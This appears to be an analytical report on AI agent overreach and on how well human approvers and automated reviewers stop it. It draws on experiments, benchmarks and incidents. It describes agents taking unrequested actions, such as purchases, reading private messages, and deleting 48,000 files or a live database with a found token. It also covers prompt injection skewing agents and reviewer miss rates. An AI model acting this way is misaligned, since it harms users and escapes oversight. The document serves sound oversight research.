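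The wording of the request also affects how often agents overreach. In a separate post about a test of "overeager" coding agents, Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports that Claude Code never overreached when the prompt explicitly stated what the user had consented to, but did so in 17.1% of cases without that statement. Most real prompts don't include one, so a test with carefully written instructions would underestimate how often agents overreach in real use.

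The agent's software also affects the overreach rate. OwnYourAI gives rates of 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, which acted directly in that test, and 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asked the user before continuing. This is about the closest these tests come to comparing agents with and without an approval step. But the two products differ in many other ways, and OpenHands may have overreached less simply because stopping to ask gave it fewer opportunities.

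Zhang and colleagues also designed their tasks to be unusually difficult. Every task contains some pressure to overreach, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut, and 118 of the 286 contain a malicious instruction or a forged permission. Ordinary work presumably has far fewer of these, which would make 19.2% too high for ordinary work. But the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, and runs lasted about five minutes, so they would have missed other kinds of overreach and anything that develops over days. That would make the figure too low.

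To use such a rate, a team needs to know what share of its own tasks resemble the test. If 1 in 200 tasks put that kind of pressure on the agent, and the agent overreached in 19.2% of those, it would overreach in about 1 task in 1,000. If 1 in 10 tasks did, it would overreach in about 1 in 50. None of these tests measures that share, but a team could estimate it by checking how many of a few hundred recent tasks contained a vague instruction, a tempting shortcut or text from a stranger.

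## How many harmful actions human approvers stop

To estimate the added risk, a team needs to know its approvers' catch rate (the share of harmful actions they stop) as well as how often its agents attempt harmful actions. Ordinary logs don't contain the catch rate, because they record which actions a person allowed but not which of those were harmful. Measuring it requires showing people actions already known to be wrong and counting the refusals. In the two experiments closest to this, people stopped between 40% and 76% of such actions, depending on the design. The rate in real use is probably lower, because harmful actions are rarer and often harder to recognise.

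### A simulated day with seven unauthorised actions

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan asked 113 US residents to supervise an AI assistant through one scripted day. None of them worked in the software industry. The assistant sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and wrapped up their travel plans, proposing 18 actions along the way. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach:

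- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 of travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

One group chose whether to allow or deny each action. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

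| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review with escalation | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

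The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, which they couldn't have known when they wrote the rule.

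The 39.6% figure covers all seven overreach actions for every participant, whether or not the rules sent them to a prompt, while the approval rates given earlier are per prompt. The comparison is still between whole designs, so it can't show which feature of the rules made people more permissive.

In automated review, the model escalated all seven overreach actions, so every one that went ahead had been approved by a person. The result therefore doesn't measure how well the model did. If escalated actions had simply stayed blocked, this design would have stopped all seven, but it would also have blocked three of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. Seven scripted actions are far too few to estimate a model's error rate, but they do show that a person who answers escalations can approve harmful actions as well as stop them.

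Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone to even up the group sizes. The later recruitment doesn't affect the figures for the other two groups. Counting only people recruited in the first phase, the rules group still blocked 25.0 points less than the group asked to approve every action, although this leaves only 16 people in the rules group.

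The lack of real stakes is a bigger limitation. Participants received $10, and nothing they approved affected their own money or messages. People might guard their real bank account more closely. On the other hand, these participants had nothing to do except supervise, in a session of about 11 minutes. Those who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each decision, and those with an automated reviewer spent about 12. A developer who has already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon and has other work to finish might spend less time on each.

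### Which actions count as harmful

The 59.6% is an average over very different actions. Among people who approved everything by hand, 79% refused the public post and only 12% refused the call to the airport. They refused each of the other five actions between 65% and 68% of the time.

The airport call is overreach because nobody asked for it, but it is hard to see who it would hurt. Excluding it raises the group's catch rate from 59.6% to 67.6%, and counting only the public post as harmful raises it to 79%, although the approvers' decisions are the same in each case. A team estimating expected loss therefore has to decide which actions cause a loss before it looks at the refusals, so that it can't pick a definition to get the catch rate it wants.

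Some of the other approvals may not have been mistakes either. A traveller offered $12 insurance may decide that it's a good idea, in which case the approval step has worked as intended. Before the simulated day in Yan's study, participants said whether an assistant should ever take various actions of this kind. In the rules group, 56 prompts concerned overreach that the same person had earlier said should never happen, and people approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may have approved them without much thought.

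Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the fewest harmful actions, so approvers' own assessments can't replace measuring how many they stop.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Yan's results also help interpret the acceptance rates that companies publish, such as Anthropic's 93% for manual prompts in Claude Code. The people who reviewed every action approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreach. Overreach made up 39% of the actions they saw, so they approved about 73% overall.

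Suppose the same people supervised an agent that overreached in only 1% of its actions. If they judged each action as before, they would accept 93.6% of them and still stop about 60% of the overreach. Someone who read nothing and refused 6.4% of actions at random would have the same acceptance rate but stop only 6.4% of the overreach, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show how much overreach an approver stops.

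The reason is that three unknown quantities determine how often people refuse:

**share refused = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × share of harmless actions refused**

When harmful actions are rare, the last term accounts for nearly all refusals. In the earlier worked example, 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. If an approver who catches every harmful action and one who catches none refuse harmless actions equally often, their acceptance rates differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A rise in acceptance from 93% to 97% could mean that the agent improved, that people stopped reading the commands, or that they became less strict about harmless ones.

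### Harm that the approver can't see

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", which made the approver's job about as easy as it can be. Approvers often have a harder task, because nothing they are shown reveals that the action is harmful.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied people working with agents that an attacker had manipulated. The 303 participants each completed three of nine tasks. In one task, participants acted as a hiring manager and asked an agent to pick the best candidate, but a hidden note in one CV skewed the ranking. In another, a corrupted travel tool inflated the price of a competitor's ticket. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

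When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something wrong. The share was 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task when the output looked suspicious. Fewer could correctly say what was wrong, from 2.7% with the opening notice to 17.2% with the alert.

These figures measure what participants noticed, not what they stopped, and participants were not approving individual actions, so the figures are not catch rates. They are still relevant because someone who notices nothing has no reason to refuse. The interrupting alert is the condition most like an approval prompt, but it appeared only when something seemed wrong, which gave it an advantage over an approval prompt. The comparison between warnings is less reliable than the low overall figures, because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people but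 reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60.

The alert helped more when people could check easily. In a web-search task, 50% of people who saw the alert noticed a problem, compared with 9.8% of those who saw only the opening notice. In the travel task, where people had to compare itineraries and prices, the alert raised the figure only from 7.9% to 15%. The name-field migration is more like the travel task, since the developer has to find and open a configuration file to check.

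Expertise didn't help much either. With only the opening notice, 6.8% of participants with advanced technical skills noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others. The groups are too small to show that experts do worse, as Li and colleagues suggest, but a company shouldn't assume that its engineers would do much better than Yan's participants. People who felt sure they could spot problems with AI were no better at it.

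Reports from real use show the same problem with unclear prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. They judged that user review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. In 31, the user saw an approval prompt that gave too little information. Some reports belong to both groups.

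One such prompt was for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Another showed a long shell script for replacing one word in a file, with an option to turn off future prompts for that type of command.

As with the incident registry, nobody knows how many actions ran under each arrangement, so these counts don't show that automatic approval is more than twice as dangerous as unclear prompts. Restoring the prompt might not have helped many of the 80 users either, if all they saw was something like `python3 setup.py`. The 31 cases are more informative about catch rates because somebody was asked and the harm still happened, as we would expect to see if catch rates were low.

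### Whether approval wears itself out

Every figure so far comes from people who approved actions for less than an hour, or from reports that don't say how long the user had been approving them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents makes people worse at it, so they catch a smaller share of harmful actions the longer they do the job.

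They argue that agents ask for approval so often that people tire and stop reading the requests. Because the agent is usually right, people also get into the habit of accepting its proposals even when they are wrong, known as automation bias. They also argue that people lose practice at the task they are supposed to judge, because the agent now does it. For example, a developer who hasn't written a migration for a year is less likely to see what is wrong with one.

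In 1983, long before AI agents, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less skilled and aware its operator becomes, and so the less prepared to step in when the system needs help. Mitchell and colleagues add a newer concern. If developers train models on signals such as user approval, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for sounding confident. That would raise the base rate while the catch rate falls, but this is still a hypothesis.

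The evidence for fatigue is mostly self-reported. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may well understate this. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, their catch rate for the most damaging actions could stay steady even as their average attention declines.

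Yan's experiment showed no sign of fatigue. People who answered 10 prompts were no stricter about overreach than people who answered 18. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so this result is weak evidence about a developer who sees hundreds a day.

If fatigue is strong enough, asking approvers about every action is less safe than asking about only some. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated an approver who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and less reliable with each one after that. When the system escalated all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated only the riskiest 64%. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible, but not at what point it begins.

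The best long-term data come from code review, where people inspect a finished pull request. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code over about seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's first tenth of reviews and their last.

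Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code from the agents could also explain this pattern, because reviewers reading just as carefully would find fewer problems, and so approve more and comment less. All the agents received updates during the period, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

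Other results do support habit as an explanation. Approval was more closely related to how many agent reviews a person had done than to the date, whereas better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. Reviewers also became stricter, if anything, about human-written code in the same projects. Still, experience may have taught them which agents' work to trust. To find out whether agents had improved or reviewers had become less attentive, someone would have to check the approved code and count the faults reviewers missed.

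The case for skill loss is weaker. Some of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and doesn't readily extend to a developer's ability to spot a bad command. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This explains why approving is harder than searching, but it doesn't show that people get worse at approving.

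If fatigue is the main problem, removing routine approval prompts should make people more careful with the rest. It won't help if the main problem is skill loss, and may make that loss worse by giving people even less contact with the work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people should regularly do the underlying task without AI, which takes time the agent was supposed to save.

### When harmful actions are rare

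Even a fresh and skilled approver may do worse in real use than in an experiment, because experiments contain so many harmful actions. In Yan's simulated day, 39% of the actions were harmful. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the things people look for in cancer screening and airport baggage checks turn up well under 1% of the time. Dangerous agent actions may be just as rare.

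People miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it particularly stubborn. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

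The fourfold increase can't apply directly to approval, because Yan's approvers already missed 40% of the overreach and four times that is more than 100%. Reading a one-line request is also different from searching a cluttered image. But drifting attention could affect both tasks, so a catch rate from an experiment where a third or half of the actions are harmful is more likely to be too high than too low.

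### Prompts that state the consequence

If approvers miss harmful actions because the prompt hides important information, a better prompt might help them catch more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each decided on 12 requests. Half of the requests were malicious.

In the main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

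Each volunteer saw one of four types of prompt. The most detailed type included the user's original instruction and the fact that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows", but not whether this broke the instruction.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
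| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts in any form. Stating the consequence may have helped more than leaving people to work it out from a log, but the adjusted improvement of 7.9 points has an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with each prompt.

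A person or program also has to work out the consequence that the prompt states. Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that traces where each file's contents came from, and in a separate test it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses one, the prompt will describe a harmful action as if it were ordinary, and an approver who has learned to trust these statements may be less likely to look further. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that the next study should give people deliberately wrong summaries.

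Better prompts also take longer to review. Replacing the short description with the stated consequence adds about 17 seconds per decision. For the 100,000 monthly actions in the worked example, that comes to 469 hours, or about $28,000. With no automated reviewer, the higher catch rate would stop roughly 31 more harmful actions, a benefit of $15,400, but people would also refuse about 5,800 more harmless ones. If a rule could pick out the riskiest 2% of actions, and those included all the harmful ones, using the better prompt only for them would cost about $560 in extra time and would easily be worth it.

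These figures assume that people would behave as they did when half of the requests were malicious. If only 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, they would probably refuse a smaller share of both the harmful and the harmless actions.

### Planting harmful actions

A team can measure its approvers' catch rate by mixing known bad actions with the real ones and blocking the bad ones from running even if approved. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for noticing when an approver's attention is fading. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse in performance reviews.

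Planting errors measures approvers' attention but may not improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screeners did not detect more with added test cases than with two people checking each case. A team that wants to prevent losses may therefore do better with a second approver, if it can afford one.

Planted actions also have to stay rare, or they make harmful actions seem common and inflate the catch rate. If one in every 500 prompts contains a planted action, a team needs 10,000 prompts to collect 20 results. If its approvers refuse 12 of the 20, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. In the worked example without an automated reviewer, that interval means removing the human adds between $18,000 and $40,500 of risk a month.

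## Replacing the human approver with a model

Teams that stop asking a person to approve each action often hand the decision to an automated reviewer, as Claude Code now does by default. If every harmful action costs the same and nothing else changes, the risk added by the switch is:

**added risk = (harmful actions only the person stops − harmful actions only the model stops) × loss after recovery**

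The result is negative if the model stops more than the person did. Actions that both would stop or both would allow don't affect the result. Most published tests report the error rate of only one approver, which isn't enough to calculate either number in the brackets.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode allows reads and most edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier. A model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same information again, this time reasoning through the case before deciding. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't sway it with a persuasive justification.

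### Anthropic's three tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions when it introduced auto mode.

| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreach actions | Overreach allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Leaks allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

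The second stage makes auto mode usable by cutting wrongful blocks by a factor of about 20, but it also more than doubles the amount of overreach that gets through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine misses, which gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate. With the worked example's 100 harmful actions a month, the monthly loss would be between $4,500 and $15,000. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 during the test, but Anthropic now runs it on Sonnet 5 by default.

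The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so they provide little evidence about harm that nobody noticed. A larger sample collected the same way would have the same problem. Suppose agents propose 100 harmful actions and staff notice 60. A classifier that misses 17% of those 60 lets about 10 through. Its true miss rate could be anywhere from 10%, if it catches all of the other 40, to 50%, if it catches none of them.

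### Why 17% and 40% can't be subtracted

In Yan's experiment, people missed 40% of the overreach when every action needed their approval. The classifier missed 17%, but the difference does not establish that switching to auto mode would stop 23 more of every 100 harmful actions, or save $11,500 a month in the worked example.

But the two rates were measured on different actions. Yan's participants supervised an assistant that handled email and travel, while Anthropic's cases came from its employees' work with a coding agent. Either set could be harder. The model reviewer in Yan's experiment escalated all seven overreach actions, so its miss rate on them was zero. On the cases that entered Anthropic's set because an employee denied them, the human miss rate is zero by construction. The model can look much better than people or clearly worse, depending on which set of actions a team picks.

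A fair comparison would give the human approvers and the model the same actions, and judge both by one definition of harm that the testers set beforehand. It would record both decisions on each action, because totals don't show how often the two agree. It would also include harmless actions, because otherwise an approver that refused everything would get a perfect score. The people should be working as they normally do, on a project they know, with harmful actions as rare as in real use.

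### The same commands put to both

Anthropic met several of these conditions in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands. The published totals imply these results:

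| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Auto mode missed 6 commands that testers stopped, but it stopped 800 that testers let through, so replacing the person with the model greatly reduces risk for these commands.

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16. If the human in the worked example caught 5% of what the reviewer missed, removing the human would add about $500 a month instead of $6,000.

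Anthropic's testers had a far lower catch rate than the participants in the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues. The testers' situation was closer to ordinary use, because they were busy coding and saw just one dangerous command, while the participants only had to judge requests. However, like the participants, the testers had nothing of their own to lose.

The commands were also "clearly dangerous" from their text, which is what the classifier judges, so the results may not extend to a migration command that doesn't name its database. Anthropic doesn't report how often either approver wrongly refused a command in this study.

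Testers in the study blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is some evidence of fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, so if the pipeline flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage falls even if just as much harm occurs.

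When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it called the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who run Claude Code with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. In August it concluded that auto mode matches or outperforms the average user. The two claims are consistent because the average user doesn't review actions carefully. A company whose database administrator reads every migration could still be worse off after switching to auto mode.

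### AmPermBench and unstated rules

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates with AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, in which the request deliberately leaves unclear what the agent may touch. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. That figure includes file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues say these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% because the workload was different.

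In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). An action is "out of scope" here if it affected something the benchmark's answer key doesn't allow.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Tasks ending with an out-of-scope change |
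|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 13 of 128 (10%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 54 of 128 (42%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 24 of 128 (19%) |

The first two columns count only actions that reached the reviewer, so Claude Code's 54% should be compared with the earlier 70.3%, not 81.0%. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the product and the labelling method changed between the two studies. Nor can the reviewers be ranked by these percentages, because each judged only its own agent's actions. Codex's higher share of bad outcomes came partly from its agent, which proposed 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 24 from Claude Code's agent.

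The counts also vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's reviewer, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another. None of the three reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

But the reviewers may not have been at fault. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only that user's files, but the request never says so. A colleague on the same team might know this without being told. Neither study had people review the actions, so it is unknown how much such knowledge would help a human approver.

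When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrongful blocks fell to 2% or 3%. A stronger reviewer model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It did for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

Stating the rules also changed the agents' behaviour. In 384 new runs with the rules included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action, so the base rate fell along with the miss rate. These rules were complete because they came from the answer key, and a real team's rules won't be. Still, a team that replaces a knowledgeable approver with a model could recover some of the lost protection by writing down what that person knew.

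Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found a similar benefit on synthetic actions. Adding examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover raised one model's catch rate from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut the share of harmless actions the model interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for a company that sells an approval product, though the pattern held for most of the 23 models compared.

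### What OpenAI and Cursor report

The makers of other coding agents publish figures that look much better than AmPermBench's. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer for Codex denied 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases. On AmPermBench, a later version of the reviewer blocked only 7% of out-of-scope actions. Its decisions also depend on how much damage an action could do. After Yang and colleagues stated the rules, it blocked all 46 high-risk actions but approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk ones, among the out-of-scope actions it rated as poorly authorised. If its risk ratings are right, the actions it missed are less harmful than a simple count suggests.

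Trębacz and colleagues also show how much approval work the reviewer saves. In their illustration of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The reviewer checks the other 720 and denies 7. The agent finds a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and asks the user after the other 3, so the user answers 3 requests instead of 720.

The coding tool Cursor has a similar reviewer. It blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption, according to the maker's own figures in Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Some enterprise customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The 4% covers only reviewed actions, so the drop from 40% isn't necessarily a tenfold improvement.

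Cursor's figures measure inconvenience to users. The company tested its reviewer on 6,122 labelled actions from internal use plus synthetic dangerous ones, but Gomes and McPeak don't give a miss rate. The 4% alone doesn't show how much harm the reviewer stops, just as acceptance rates alone don't show how much harm human approvers stop.

### Harm with and without a reviewer

Another way to test a reviewer is to run an agent with and without it and count the harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this on 682 coding tasks where an agent causes damage if it carries out the request carelessly. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval and in 14.8% with auto mode. On 102 tasks where the damage came from a tool that the command started, the rates were 71.6% and 62.7%. That difference is nine tasks and could easily be due to chance.

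These differences are closer to a marginal risk than any miss rate is, but they measure the effect of removing the model rather than the person it replaced. Wu and colleagues also used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier and ran the agent without approval in different software, so the results don't directly measure the product Anthropic ships.

A reviewer can also have an excellent record because it has little to stop. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with hostile text succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with approvals bypassed, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Codex's reviewer and 19.03% with full access. Full access also removes the sandbox, so that larger gap isn't all due to the reviewer.

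Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, gives the reviewer model more information by running each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reporting the effects. It keeps the result only if the reviewer approves. When they used it in place of auto mode's classifier, with the same agent and reviewer model, harm on the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. One of those tasks was a database migration that also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had asked for. Caper blocked it because the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

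A trial run works when the database is a file in the workspace. If a migration targets a live database on another server, the trial run would either change the real data or, with the network switched off as in Caper, show only a failed attempt to connect.

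## How speed and reversibility change the value of approval

Stopping a harmful action prevents the loss that would remain after recovery. The worked example sets that loss at $500 every time, but real losses vary, largely because actions differ in how quickly they do damage and how much of it people can undo. They range from an edit that version control can reverse in seconds to an email that nobody can recall.

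The argument for approving some actions in advance and reviewing others later rests on three premises:

1. A check prevents harm only if it comes before the harm is final.
2. Harm that people can undo costs only the recovery and the disruption in the meantime.
3. The faster an agent acts, the less a person watching can interrupt.

If all three premises are true, approval in advance is worth most for fast, irreversible actions, and a later review may be enough for slow or reversible ones. The first premise is close to true by definition. The other two are mostly right, but several recent accidents complicate them.

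### A simple loss model

When a harmful action goes ahead, the loss is roughly:

**loss = fixed loss + damage per second × seconds until the damage stops**

Fixed loss is the harm that is complete and permanent as soon as the action happens. When an email sends one customer's records to another, almost all the harm is fixed loss. When a shop's website shows a wrong price, almost all the loss builds up over time until someone corrects it. If the error costs $2 a minute, the shop loses $10 when someone catches it after five minutes, but about $20,000 when it goes unnoticed until the weekly review.

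Approval in advance can prevent both parts of the loss. Watching the agent or reviewing its work later can only reduce the second part, by shortening the time it has to grow.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted most of a live project. According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, or second copy, of the project. The existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

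The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there too. It deleted 55,550 files in all, 48,218 of them live by the developer's count. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says the post is no longer on Reddit. The reported figures work out to about 468 live files lost per second, so someone who was watching the script and stopped it after 10 seconds would have lost about 4,700 files, while refusing to approve it would have prevented any loss.

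Suppose each lost file costs $1 to recreate. Suppose also that with a backup from the previous evening, recovering from the whole accident would take only ten hours of restoring and redoing work, or $600 at the worked example's $60 an hour.

| What happens | Live files deleted | Loss without a backup | Loss with a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 48,218 | $48,218 | $600 |
| A watcher stops the script after 10 seconds | About 4,700 | About $4,700 | Up to $600 |
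| An approver refuses the script | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| An approver catches 60% of such scripts (average) | About 19,300 | About $19,300 | $240 |

An approval step prevents the loss only when the approver refuses, which is why the last row matters. On average, an approver who catches 60% of such scripts prevents as much loss as a watcher who always takes 41 seconds to react. A watcher who always reacted within 10 seconds would prevent more loss than an approver who catches fewer than 90%.

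But nobody would have reacted that fast here, because the developer was expecting a cleanup, and a script that deletes the wrong files looks much like one that deletes the right ones. Anyone who took longer than 103 seconds to notice would have saved nothing.

An approver would also have struggled to spot the mistake. Deleting an old copy was reasonable, and the approver would have needed to know that the copy contained junctions and that this script would follow them. A backup works even if nobody understands the script, and in the table it cuts the value of the same approver from about $28,900 per harmful script to $360.

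The developer had no current copy of the project elsewhere. The script also damaged the local folder where Git, the version control system, keeps its records, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the file history was unrecoverable. Losing a few important files from that folder can ruin a project's history, so the first ten seconds might have done far more than the tenth of the damage implied by the model's assumption of steady damage.

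### PocketOS: nine seconds, then two days

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and sent the request using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

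The deletion took nine seconds and was a single request, so a person watching could not have limited the loss by stopping the agent partway. Approval in advance was the only human check that could have prevented it. An approver would have had a decent chance of catching it, because the request contained the word `volumeDelete` and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. However, the request identified the volume only by a code. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and an approver in a hurry might have guessed the same.

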